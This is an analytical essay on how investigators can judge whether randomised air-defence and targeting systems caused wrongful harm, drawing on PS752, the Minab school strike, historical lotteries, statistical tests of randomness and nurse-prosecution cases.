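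Iran said the unit had been on standby until five minutes before Flight PS752 took off, which would explain why nobody had noticed. The Canadian team doubted this because a unit would normally have been operating when an attack was expected. The unit's records might settle the matter, but the team had no access to them.

Investigators of the battery could apply the same reasoning by comparing every track from that evening with civilian radar. If all the tracks were off by the same angle, a set-up error would be a much better explanation than enemy spoofing, because an enemy would have little reason to rotate every airliner's track by 105 degrees. If only the transport's track was wrong, they should look harder at deception or an intermittent fault.

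An Iranian general raised the possibility of enemy interference, saying that the operator could not reach his superior because of either a clogged network or jamming. The Global Affairs Canada team found no evidence that jamming or electronic warfare had disrupted communications, and considered an overloaded system consistent with its assessment. Jamming would have removed a chance to correct an error the crew had already made, but it would not have misaligned the radar.

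Neither government was a neutral investigator. Iran's board treated the military's conduct as outside its scope, which left most of the blame with one operator. The Canadian team relied partly on classified information that outsiders can't check, and it had not examined the launcher. The 105-degree figure still comes only from Iran, and the Canadian team could say only that its information was consistent with a misalignment.

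### The school at Minab

At Minab, the false input appears to have been an old database entry. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The missiles were aimed at a site on US Central Command's target list, so this was not a case of an autonomous weapon choosing the wrong target.

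Within two weeks, several news organisations reported a preliminary Pentagon finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that it had play markings on the ground by 2018. The Los Angeles Times reports that one American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting.

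The target also passed through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from many sources and helps staff choose and plan strikes. The site already had an outdated military classification when it went into Maven, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said some staff had relied too much on the software and expected it to flag stale information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

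Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to help rank targets. No official finding published so far describes what Claude did with this target. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had supplied the stale data. The error probably did start there. But Maven had also cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes, and some of the staff who might have used those hours to check the site thought the software was checking it. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site either, after the Pentagon cut Central Command's team from ten people to one.

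After the strike, Palantir added functions that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. This suggests such a check was feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone had asked for one earlier.

Most of the detail about AI comes from unnamed officials and a single line of reporting. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* credits Bloomberg for the same findings and quotations that appear in the Los Angeles Times account, so the two articles do not confirm each other. The claim that the data was outdated has somewhat better support, because other organisations had reported it in March, though they may have spoken to some of the same people.

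The official investigation has not settled these points in public. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced a formal command investigation in March, under a general officer from outside Central Command. Officials later said the report had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Both houses of Congress had drafted provisions to compel the report's release, and news searches up to early December found no published report.

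A United Nations fact-finding mission did not wait for it, and in September found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", so an honest error in the data does not necessarily excuse the people who relied on it.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Iran planted the false classification. The school had a website and was labelled on online maps, which would have made a deception easy to expose. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike. Governments have a reason to prefer explanations that blame the enemy, so a board should ask for positive evidence of deception rather than infer it from false inputs alone.

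Checks on radar signals would have found nothing wrong at Minab. Investigators needed the history of the database entry, including who had last verified it, what images they had used, and where later corrections had gone. The battery may also rely on stored data, such as a list of expected flights or a map of approach routes. If its list was a day old and omitted the transport, the battery would have had false information about which aircraft were returning, even if the radar was accurate and the draw genuine.

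## Testing whether the random choices followed the approved probabilities

A replay checks only the draw that preceded the shootdown, but the battery draws a wait in every encounter, including the large majority in which the aircraft answers within two or three seconds and the length of the wait makes no difference. If operators keep records of these draws, investigators can compare hundreds of them with the approved 30%. Operators can also make this comparison themselves, well before an incident.

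### Counting the short waits

Suppose the log covers 400 encounters. A sound randomiser should give about 120 short waits (400 × 0.3), though the number will vary by chance. The *standard deviation*, the usual measure of that variation, is √(400 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9.2. About 95% of sound batteries would have a count within two standard deviations of 120, or roughly 102 to 138.

If the battery had the wrong threshold from the replay example, 0.45 instead of 0.30, it would draw about 180 short waits, 6.5 standard deviations too many. A sound randomiser would produce a count that high less than once in a billion logs. The expected number of wrongful engagements would rise only from 0.4 to about 0.6, assuming they all follow short waits. With either threshold, a battery would more likely than not get through all 400 encounters without harming a friendly aircraft, so investigators could learn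 very little from the harm alone.

Large errors can be detected sooner than this. With the threshold at 0.45, the expected excess is 3.3 standard deviations after 100 encounters. If a programmer had swapped the two probabilities, 20 encounters would give about 14 short waits instead of 6, nearly four standard deviations too many. For a small error, such as a threshold of 0.33, the expected excess would not reach three standard deviations until about 2,100 encounters, although anyone who opened the settings file would see the wrong number immediately. Counting is therefore most useful for faults that the settings don't reveal, and for randomisers whose numbers come from physical noise and so can't be recomputed.

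The count must include every encounter. If operators kept only the records of wrongful engagements, nearly all of those records would show short waits even if the randomiser worked perfectly, because the battery makes such mistakes mainly when the wait is short.

### Faults that the total can hide

A randomiser can have a serious fault and still produce close to 120 short waits.

| Fault | Short waits expected in 400 encounters | What reveals it |
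|---|---|---|
| Jams on the short wait for 12 encounters in a row | 128 | An unusually long run of short waits |
| Repeats a fixed cycle of three short and seven long waits | 120 | Short waits that never follow one another |
| Picks the short wait for 60% of transports and 27% of other aircraft | 120 | Separate counts for each type of aircraft |
| Starts from the same seed in every battery | 120 | Different batteries making identical choices |

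The jam adds only eight short waits to the expected total, less than one standard deviation. But a sound randomiser has about a one in 7,000 chance of producing 12 short waits in a row anywhere in 400 draws. To find temporary faults like this, investigators should look for long runs of the same result and compare counts between weeks, and before and after each repair or software update.

The fixed cycle fails a test of *independence*, the requirement that earlier draws not affect the probabilities of the next one. In a sound log with 120 short waits, about 36 should come directly before another short wait, but none will if the cycle spaces its short waits apart. An enemy who worked out the cycle could time an attack for a long wait, which randomisation was supposed to prevent.

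The fault affecting transports is more dangerous for friendly crews. If 40 of the 400 aircraft were transports, a sound randomiser should have given them about 12 short waits. The faulty one would give them 24, which is more than four standard deviations too many, but it would give the other aircraft slightly fewer, so the total would still be 120. This could happen if a badly designed randomiser took its numbers from the clock and the transports flew to a timetable. Investigators should also count short waits separately for each unit and time of day.

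Reused seeds are hard to detect in a single battery's log, since each battery's draws can look random. Two sound batteries should make the same choice 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so the chance that they would agree on 20 particular draws in a row is about one in 54,000. A battery that returns to the same seed after every restart has a similar problem. With the toy generator from the discussion of replay, its first three waits after each restart would always be long, long and short. A board holding a commitment to each battery's seed could also check for duplicates when the manufacturer opens the commitments.

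If the log includes the random numbers, investigators should test those too. The numbers should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 40 of the 400 should fall in each tenth of the range. A *chi-squared test* takes the difference between the actual and expected count in each tenth, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. With ten groups, a sound randomiser gives a total above 16.9 only about 5% of the time. A threshold of 0.45 would not affect this test, because the numbers would still be evenly spread. The result therefore helps investigators distinguish a faulty generator from a wrong threshold.

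### Running many tests on one log

A 5% cut-off means that one sound randomiser in twenty will fail. Mississippi applies this standard to gambling machines, under a rule quoted in *Smirnov v. Clinton*, a visa lottery case from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that is discussed below. The cut-off may be reasonable for a single test, but if investigators run 20 independent tests on a sound battery's log, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. Someone who divides the draws by hour, weekday, crew and aircraft type will probably find something that looks odd. Repeating the same test every week also creates more chances for a false alarm.

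Investigators can reduce this problem by choosing their tests before they see the log, based on how randomisers are known to fail. They can also demand stronger evidence from each test. With 20 tests, a cut-off of 0.25% for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%. This corresponds to roughly three standard deviations, so the threshold of 0.45 would still stand out easily. If they discover an unexpected pattern while exploring the data, they should look for it again in draws they haven't examined yet. (Comparing harm across a whole fleet raises a similar problem, discussed later.)

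### The draft lottery of December 1969

On 1 December 1969 the US government held a lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War. Officials put each of 366 birthdays into its own capsule and drew the capsules from a glass bowl. Men born on 14 September, the first date drawn, got draft number 1 and would be called first.

*Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) quotes a newspaper account of how officials had loaded the capsules. They put January's capsules into a box, added February's and pushed the two together with a cardboard divider, then did the same with each later month. January's capsules went through this mixing 11 times and December's only once. An officer then shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs, which his colleague counted as further mixing. Nobody stirred the capsules after pouring them into the bowl, and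 the people drawing them mostly picked from the top.

In a fair draw, each month's average draft number should have been around 183.5. *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2019) reproduces Fienberg's monthly averages, which were above that in every month from January to June and below it in every month from July to December. March had the highest average, 225.8, and December the lowest, 121.5. Men born late in the year were therefore more likely to be drafted.

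Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, calculated a correlation of −0.226 between the day of the year and the draft number. A correlation of zero would mean no overall trend, and −1 would mean that each date had a lower number than the date before it. This correlation is fairly modest, but with 366 dates a fair draw would produce one at least that far from zero less than once in 10,000 lotteries. Starr also ran a simpler test that Fienberg had suggested. Of the 183 birthdays with the lowest draft numbers, 109 were in the second half of the year and 74 in the first. A fair draw would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 2,000 lotteries.

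The bias was hard to see without a calculation. When Starr plotted all 366 dates against their draft numbers, the points looked randomly scattered. An officer scrolling through the battery's log could easily miss a bias of similar size.

The critics looked for patterns after seeing the results. According to The Harvard Crimson (1969), four MIT students had worked out the monthly averages within about two weeks. Searching this way can turn up a pattern that arose by chance. But the loading procedure gave an independent reason to expect this trend, or its reverse if the officer had poured from the other end of the box. The evidence was also strong enough to remain significant after correcting for dozens of other tests.

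The Selective Service, which ran the draft, had been warned about poor mixing by its 1940 lottery. Officials poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred. Fienberg recounts that none of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which would practically never happen if the bowl were well mixed. The agency's director acknowledged the problem in his report to the president, but his successors loaded the capsules in order again.

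The White House also knew more than it admitted. A New York Times report from January 1970, in a copy kept by Occidental College, quoted an official who called doubts about the lottery "purely speculative" and ruled out another drawing. Yet Johnson and colleagues found that a White House memo had described the problem on 13 December, and that President Nixon had learned of it by the end of that month. The results were kept, and men with the first 195 birthdays drawn were later called to serve, according to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*.

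For the next lottery, in July 1970, the Selective Service took advice from John Tukey, a Princeton statistician. The National Bureau of Standards prepared 25 random orderings of the dates and 25 of the draft numbers. Officials chose one of each at random and loaded the capsules in those orders, with the dates in one rotating cylinder and the numbers in another. They had tested the mixing beforehand with black and white capsules. They drew each date together with a number, so a random order in either cylinder was enough to make the pairing random.

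This redundancy proved useful because one cylinder's mechanism failed after half an hour, while the other turned for the planned hour, according to an account from Appalachian State University. Starr tested the results and found no evidence of bias.

Tukey warned that nobody can judge whether a process is random by looking at a single result, and that one must understand how the process works. A battery gives investigators more evidence than a yearly lottery because it repeats its draw hundreds of times. But they should still examine how the randomiser produces its numbers, so that they know which faults to test for.

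### The visa lottery of 2012

The US State Department holds a yearly visa lottery for people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. For the 2012 fiscal year, it selected about 100,000 entrants, who could then apply for about 50,000 visas. A computer was supposed to number the entries roughly in order of arrival, shuffle the numbers at random and select entries from the top of the list.

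The department had used commercial software for the shuffle for years, but this time it had a contractor write a new program. The D.C. Circuit later wrote in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012) that the program had a significant error: "it didn't randomize". It took the entries in the order of their original numbers.

The department first announced that over 90% of the winners had applied in the first two days of the thirty-day entry period. One of its former technology directors put the figure at 98% in a sworn statement. If entries had arrived evenly, a fair draw would have given those two days about 7% of the winners. The remaining 2% came from gaps that the database had left in its storage when entries arrived very quickly and had later filled with newer entries, not from a partly working shuffle.

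The entrants noticed the problem before the department did. The results went online on 1 May 2011, and the next day someone from Ukraine wrote on a message board that all the winners seemed to have applied on 5 or 6 October. The department closed the website on 5 May. By then, about 22,000 people had learned that they had won, and some had quit their jobs or sold land. The department cancelled the results on 13 May and drew again that summer.

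The visa lottery's computer program had passed its tests, but the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that testers had checked only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct. A program that didn't shuffle could pass both checks. The testers could have found the error by running a numbered list through the program and checking whether it came out in the same order. The department's independent testing team might have thought of this, but nobody had involved it.

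Some of the original winners sued to keep their places. They argued that a computer error has no aim or purpose, so the results were random in the dictionary sense. The district court rejected this argument and dismissed the case. Congress had required the department to issue visas "strictly in a random order", which the court took to mean a process that gives every entry an equal chance. The selection had also followed a rule, the order of arrival, even though nobody had intended it to. The appeals court upheld the dismissal.

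That decision interpreted an immigration law and would not bind a board investigating a weapon. But the court's reasoning applies well to a manufacturer that describes a jammed randomiser as another source of randomness. A fault can be unpredictable without its results being part of the approved distribution.

### A sound randomiser with unsound probabilities

A battery that passes all these tests probably followed the approved probabilities over the period of the log. It could still have developed a fault on the evening of the shootdown, which 400 earlier draws would not show, so investigators also need the replay. The tests also don't rule out that an enemy could predict the draws, for example by obtaining the seed.

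The tests also cannot detect a mistake in the approved probabilities themselves. If an error in its risk analysis had led the authority to approve a 45% chance of a short wait, 180 short waits in 400 encounters would still match that probability exactly. Kroll and colleagues argue that, for automated decisions in general, showing that an authority applied its rule consistently does not show that the rule was good policy.

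## What a few harmful events can and cannot prove

The batteries may draw the short wait 30% of the time, as approved, and still shoot down friendly aircraft more often than the approved one time in 1,000. This could happen if an IFF receiver registers answers late, or if the risk analysis underestimated how many friendly aircraft dive towards the base. To detect such problems, investigators can count the wrongful engagements themselves. But these are so rare that, by chance, a sound weapon may have several and a dangerous one none.

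### Comparing two rates

Suppose the fleet, meaning all the batteries of this model, has logged 400 encounters. At the approved rate of one wrongful engagement in 1,000 encounters, it would have had 0.4 wrongful engagements on average. If a fault had raised the rate to five in 1,000, the average would be 2.

The *Poisson distribution* gives the probability of each possible number of events when they are rare, don't influence one another and happen at a steady underlying rate. If the average number of events is m, the probability of exactly k events is m^k × e^(−m) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution and Applications in Quality Control* explains that the average is proportional to exposure. At the approved rate, 800 encounters would therefore give an average of 0.8 events.

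A sound fleet has a 27% chance of exactly one wrongful engagement in 400 encounters. A faulty fleet has the same chance, because the fault makes harm more likely but also raises the chance of two or more wrongful engagements. If there has been only one, the number of wrongful engagements therefore gives investigators no reason to prefer either explanation.

For any other number of harms, k, investigators can divide the probability with the fault by the probability without it. The k! cancels, and the likelihood ratio is 5^k × e^(−1.6). Each harm multiplies the ratio by five. The factor e^(−1.6) is about 0.20, so the 400 encounters lower the ratio about as much as one harm raises it.

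The board then multiplies the ratio by its prior odds. Odds of 1 to 20 mean that, before counting, the board expects one fleet with such a fault for every 20 without one.

| Wrongful engagements in 400 encounters | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the fault, prior odds 1 to 20 | Probability of the fault, prior odds 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 56% |
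| 3 | 25 | 56% | 86% |
| 4 | 126 | 86% | 97% |

The probability of a fault after three harms is only 56% because almost as many sound fleets as faulty ones would have three. Among 2,100 fleets, of which 100 have the fault and 2,000 are sound, about 18 of the faulty fleets and 14 of the sound ones would have exactly three wrongful engagements. An investigator who picked one of these 32 fleets at random would have about a 56% chance of picking a faulty one.

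The ratio also depends on which fault the board is considering. The wrong threshold of 0.45, for example, would raise the rate only to 1.5 in 1,000. Three harmful events would then give a ratio of about 2.8, which is very weak evidence.

### Why a rare cluster is weak proof

A statistician might instead report a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing is wrong. At the approved rate, the chance of three or more wrongful engagements in 400 encounters is about 0.8%. With prior odds of 1 to 20 that the weapon was defective and exactly three wrongful engagements, the probability that it was sound is 44%, so the p-value should not be read as that probability.

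Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) discuss this mistake in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society on nurses and doctors suspected of murdering patients. They compare it to confusing the probability that a dog has four legs with the probability that a four-legged animal is a dog. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the weapon was sound, so it can't also be the probability that it was sound.

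The number of fleets matters too. If a defence ministry operates 50 sound fleets and each has 400 encounters, there is about a 33% chance that at least one will have three or more wrongful engagements. Officials who investigate only that fleet may give too much weight to the 0.8% chance of this happening in any one sound fleet and forget the other 49. Green and colleagues give a similar example using a calendar. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance of eight or more on a particular day is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day has eight or more is over 93%.

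A cluster is still a good reason to look for a fault. It raised the probability of a fault from about 5% to 56%, and checking the IFF receivers could raise or lower that probability much further. The 737 rudder investigators needed the jammed-valve test as well as the repeated accidents.

### How many encounters a firm test needs

An alarm set at three harms in 400 encounters would miss most faulty fleets, because even a fleet that averages five harms per 1,000 encounters has only a 32% chance of reaching three. Investigators need more encounters. With an alarm at seven harms in 2,300 encounters, a sound fleet has less than a 1% chance of triggering it, and a fleet with five times the sound rate of harm has about a 94% chance. Investigators can raise the alarm as soon as the seventh harm occurs, because later encounters can't lower the count.

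This test gives firm proof, but only after seven friendly aircraft have been shot down, which would take a faulty fleet about 1,400 encounters on average. Smaller faults would take even longer to prove. Green and colleagues show that an increase from five bad outcomes in 400 cases to ten in another 400 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though the rate has doubled.

Testers can try to establish the rate of wrongful engagements before the weapon enters service. If they run about 3,000 independent trials without a wrongful engagement, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. At exactly one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 trials without one is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. If one wrongful engagement occurs, they need about 4,750 trials to reach the same conclusion. A good weapon can easily fail the 3,000-trial test, since even one with a true rate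 of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78% chance of at least one wrongful engagement.

Simulations can provide thousands of trials cheaply, but they only measure the risk in the simulated world. If the simulation leaves out transports that answer late, 3,000 harmless runs give no evidence about the risk to them. Repeating the same encounter 3,000 times with slightly different radar noise also provides much less information than simulating 3,000 different encounters.

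Investigators can often detect a defect sooner by counting an event more common than harm. Of every ten friendly aircraft that answer late, about three should be shot down and about seven should survive because the battery drew the long wait. The log can record all ten of these dangerous encounters. In 400 encounters, about 1.3 should be dangerous in this way at the approved rate, and about 6.7 if an IFF fault makes them five times as common. An alarm at five dangerous encounters would have a false-alarm rate of 1.2% and catch 79% of faulty fleets, while an alarm at three harms would catch only 32%.

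Testing the draws would detect a randomiser that draws the short wait too often, but this method would not, because the fault does not change the number of dangerous encounters.

### The Lucia de Berk case

Lucia de Berk, a Dutch children's nurse, came under suspicion in 2001 after a patient in her care died suddenly. Her hospital identified eight other deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious, and investigators then found more at two other places where she had worked. In 2003 a court sentenced her to life in prison. Henk Elffers, whom the court had consulted as a statistician, had calculated that a nurse had a one in 342 million chance of being present at so many incidents by coincidence.

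At the children's hospital, de Berk had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts, and all eight incidents in the data happened during those 142. Elffers assumed that every shift had the same probability of an incident and that incidents were independent. Using these assumptions, he calculated a p-value for each of three wards and multiplied them together, after correcting for the number of nurses in the first ward.

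Multiplying p-values in this way is wrong because the product shrinks with each ward a nurse has worked in, even if the nurse's record is ordinary. A nurse with a p-value of 0.5 in each of ten wards would get a combined figure of about one in 1,000. In *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) pooled the data from the three wards, kept Elffers's other assumptions, and calculated a figure of one in 3.8 million.

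They then dropped the assumption that all nurses had the same underlying rate of incidents. One nurse may call doctors sooner than another, or work more often when the sickest patients are on the ward. When the rate could vary between nurses, the probability of an innocent nurse seeing at least 14 incidents in de Berk's 201 shifts rose to one in 49. Green and colleagues say it may have been as high as one in 25.

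The figure of one in 49 is also uncertain. Gill and colleagues describe the variation they assumed as modest, but it implies a two-thirds chance that, of two nurses picked at random, one has at least twice the other's rate. They had no measurements showing that nurses vary this much. Their calculation still shows that the figure of one in 342 million depended heavily on an assumption nobody had checked.

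Batteries probably vary too, since a fleet guarding busy transport bases will have more late IFF answers than one guarding quiet bases. Suppose fleets' rates vary as Gill and colleagues assumed nurses' rates do, and the averages are still one in 1,000 for sound fleets and five in 1,000 for faulty ones. The chance of three or more harms in a sound fleet then rises from 0.8% to 2.3%. The likelihood ratio for exactly three harms falls from 25 to about 6, and the probability of a fault falls from 56% to 23%. Investigators should therefore measure how much sound fleets differ before relying on the simple Poisson model.

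Elffers had also used the children's hospital data twice, first to identify de Berk as a suspect and then to test the suspicion. He tried to correct for this by multiplying that ward's result by 27, the number of nurses who worked there. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, point out that he could equally have used the number of nurses in the hospital or the whole country. They discarded the children's hospital data and analysed only the two wards at the other hospital. When they allowed for the different rates in those wards, they got a probability of 0.022, or about one in 45.

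They also calculated likelihood ratios from the second hospital's data using the Poisson model, and got about 91 or 25, depending on whether the normal rate included de Berk's own shifts. The lower figure happens to match the ratio for three harms in the battery's 400 encounters. But a murderous nurse is far rarer than a faulty weapon. Aart de Vos, an econometrician who joined the public debate, put the prior probability that de Berk was a murderer at one in 100,000. A ratio of 25 would raise that to about one in 4,000. The same ratio raises the probability of the fault in the battery to 56%, because the board started with odds of 1 to 20.

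A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, after experts had challenged both the statistics and the medical evidence. Neither she nor the original investigators could explain why so many incidents happened on her shifts, but later reviewers found several possible innocent reasons. For example, she had been promoted to harder tasks, and at about the same time the hospital had begun moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward.

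Likewise, even overwhelming evidence that a fleet's rate of harmful events has increased does not show that the weapon is defective, because an enemy or a squadron's slow transponders could also have caused the increase. Green and colleagues mention a rise in deaths on an English neonatal ward that aroused suspicion until a statistician identified the date it began. A doctor recognised that date as the one when the ward's milk formula supplier changed. Investigators of the battery should also look for anything that changed when the rate did.

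### How the counting goes wrong

A common mistake is to choose the period after seeing the harm. Suppose a fleet with no design defect has 4,000 encounters. The chance of three or more wrongful engagements in the first 400 is 0.8%, but the chance that some stretch of 400 consecutive encounters contains at least three is about 16%. An investigator who starts counting just before the first wrongful engagement and stops just after the third will find any such stretch, and may then report 0.8% instead of 16%. Investigators should use a period they would have chosen anyway, such as the time since the last software update.

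A board could also follow Meester and colleagues and exclude the shootdown that prompted the inquiry. If there were three shootdowns, the remaining two would give a ratio of about 5 and a 20% probability of a fault. This approach is cautious but discards real evidence. The board could reasonably count all three if the ministry had fixed the period in advance and was monitoring every fleet.

St George's Hospital in London faced this problem in 2000, when it suspended heart transplants because more patients seemed to be dying. Newspapers reported that eight of the last ten had died. Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues (2004), in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates*, later examined all 371 operations in the programme, counting deaths within 30 days. By that definition, five of the last ten patients had died, and the only stretch with eight deaths in ten had come much earlier.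 They applied seven tests with a benchmark death rate of 15%. At the end of the series, three tests indicated that the rate had been too high and four did not. They concluded that nobody can calculate the chance of a false alarm if investigators decide to test, and choose the test, after the bad results.

Counting harms but not encounters is worse. Three wrongful engagements give a likelihood ratio of 25 in favour of the fault if there were 400 encounters, but about 1,300 against it if there were 3,000, because three is then exactly the number expected at the approved rate. The Patriot fratricide percentages had a similar weakness, since nobody had counted the friendly aircraft that passed safely.

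*Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2022) describes a related mistake in the case of Ben Geen, an English nurse convicted in 2006 of murdering two patients and harming others. The hospital's team had access to about 4,000 patient records but looked only at events during his shifts. All three researchers consider the conviction unsafe, and Geen's defence team had approached one of them. Whether or not they are right about the conviction, nobody can show that a nurse's shifts were unusual without examining other people's shifts.

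Missing reports can distort the count even when investigators include every encounter they know about. At de Berk's children's hospital, the probability of all eight recorded incidents falling in her shifts by chance was one in nine million under Elffers's assumptions. If staff had forgotten eight incidents in the 887 shifts other people worked, an error rate of less than 1%, the probability would have been one in 1,889.

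Near misses with the battery are especially likely to go unreported. An operator who stops a shot at a friendly aircraft may not report it because nobody was hurt, but after a fatal shootdown crews will be more careful to report such events. If crews reported half the near misses before the shootdown and all of them afterwards, the rate would appear to double without any change in the battery. Automatic logs are therefore much better evidence than crew reports.

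Someone must also decide which events to count, and knowing about the suspect can bias that decision. Green and colleagues imagine a hospital where an innocent nurse arrives just before the death rate doubles for other reasons. Unbiased experts would classify 10 deaths as suspicious in the year before she came and 20 in the year after. Experts who know when she was present may classify fewer of the earlier deaths as suspicious and more of the later ones. If they count 5 before and 30 after, the twofold increase becomes sixfold. The remedy is to keep the experts from knowing who was on duty. Analysts who decide whether a destroyed aircraft was friendly, or whether an encounter was a near miss, should likewise not know which software the battery was running.

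Finally, encounters may not be independent. Suppose three transports fly home in formation, all with the same wrong IFF code, and the battery shoots them down. Counting three harms in the Poisson model gives a ratio of 25, but they had one cause, so the board should probably count one event, which gives a ratio of 1.0. In the 1994 Black Hawk case, one misidentification led to the loss of two helicopters. Grouping related losses can be a matter of judgement, so investigators should set the grouping rule before they see the total and also publish the ungrouped count.

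### Control charts

Operators can avoid many of these mistakes by monitoring the weapon from its first day in service. Factories monitor production with control charts, which Walter Shewhart developed to separate ordinary variation from a change in the process. An inspector plots the number of defects in each period and draws limits around the average, usually three standard deviations away. The inspector looks for a specific cause when a point falls outside the limits and treats the other points as probably ordinary variation. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* explains that the limits on hospital charts help people avoid overreacting to the latest or most extreme result.

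These charts work badly for rare events. If the fleet has 50 encounters a week, the approved rate gives an average of 0.05 wrongful engagements a week, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 and an upper limit of about 0.72. A single wrongful shootdown exceeds that limit, so commanders learn nothing from the chart that they didn't already know. The manual from SAS, a software company, includes a similar chart of accidental needle injuries in a hospital, with an upper limit below one a week.

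A longer period helps a little. With 400 encounters per point, the upper limit is 2.3, so three harms would raise the alarm. But each point would cover eight weeks. If a faulty software update arrived in the sixth week, most of the encounters in that point would involve the old software.

*Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* discusses another option, which is to plot the gap between one event and the next. A sound fleet should average 1,000 encounters between wrongful engagements. The chance of another within ten encounters of the last is about 1%, so a gap that short would be a reasonable trigger for an alarm. But a fleet with the fivefold fault has only about a 5% chance of such a short gap, so one gap provides very little information, and most faulty fleets would not trigger the alarm at their next wrongful engagement.

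A *cusum chart*, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running score of results. For the battery, each wrongful engagement could add 400 points and each harmless encounter subtract one, with the score never dropping below zero. These numbers come from the likelihood ratio, in which about 400 harmless encounters cancel one harm. If harms occur at encounters 100, 250 and 380, the score reaches about 920. If at least 400 harmless encounters separate each harm from the next, the score never rises above 400. The designers would choose an alarm level by calculating how often a sound fleet would reach it.

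*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares the two approaches on escalator maintenance records. The cusum chart signaled a change by the sixteenth observation, while the Shewhart chart never did because it responds only to isolated large deviations. The researchers were testing their own version of the cusum chart, so the comparison may favor it, but cusum charts are generally better at detecting small, lasting changes.

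No chart can make up for having very few cases. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital that treats seven patients when the normal failure rate is 1.25%. The hospital has a 92% chance of seeing no failures, and still has an 84% chance if the odds of failure double, so no analysis of those seven patients could detect the difference. An army with one battery and a few dozen encounters has much the same problem, and should pool its records with other users if it can.

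### Restricting a weapon on weaker evidence

Waiting for a firm test before doing anything may be impractical in a war. At ten encounters a day, the fleet would take more than seven months to log 2,300, and by then the war might be over or the fault might have killed several more crews. Commanders can restrict a weapon on much weaker evidence than a board needs to blame someone, because they can lift a mistaken restriction, whereas a mistaken finding may end an innocent person's career.

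How much proof is needed depends on how much harm each mistake would do. The fivefold fault would cause four extra wrongful engagements in every 1,000 encounters. Suppose that using only the long wait would prevent these engagements, but that attackers would exploit the predictable fifteen seconds and cause damage equivalent to half an aircraft per 1,000 encounters. Using only the long wait is then worthwhile if the probability of the fault is above 12.5% (0.5/4). With prior odds of 1 to 20, the probability is 5% after one harm in 400 encounters and 20% after two, so commanders should keep the random wait after one harm and switch to the long wait after two. A board that had to find the fault more likely than not would need a third harm.

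If an attack were expected and the predictable wait meant losing the equivalent of two aircraft per 1,000 encounters, the commanders would need a probability above 50%, and they too would wait for a third harmful event. These losses are hypothetical and would be hard to estimate in practice, but a commander who decides either way is making some guess about them.

Commanders who act on weak evidence will also restrict some sound weapons, because a sound fleet has about a 6% chance of two or more wrongful engagements in 400 encounters. Poloniecki and colleagues warned that in a hospital without monitoring, a run of poor results will eventually interrupt a service and damage confidence in it, and that a later inquiry may be unable to repair the damage. Commanders should therefore say in advance what would end the restriction, such as a clean inspection of the IFF receivers and no unexplained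 late answers in the log. Investigators must count encounters under the restriction separately, because the restriction changes the weapon's rate of harm. A board that later considers blame should not treat the restriction as evidence of a fault, since the commanders may have imposed it when they thought the weapon was probably sound.

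## When the approved behaviour was itself the mistake

Suppose the battery has passed every check so far. The draw was genuine, the unit matched its specification, the inputs were true, and over several thousand encounters the rate of wrongful engagements is close to the approved one in 1,000. The specification may still be flawed, as were the broad criteria that Patriot applied correctly to the Tornado. The average rate can't rule this out, because it can be the same whether the risk is spread evenly or falls almost entirely on a few crews.

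### How one situation can supply most of the harm

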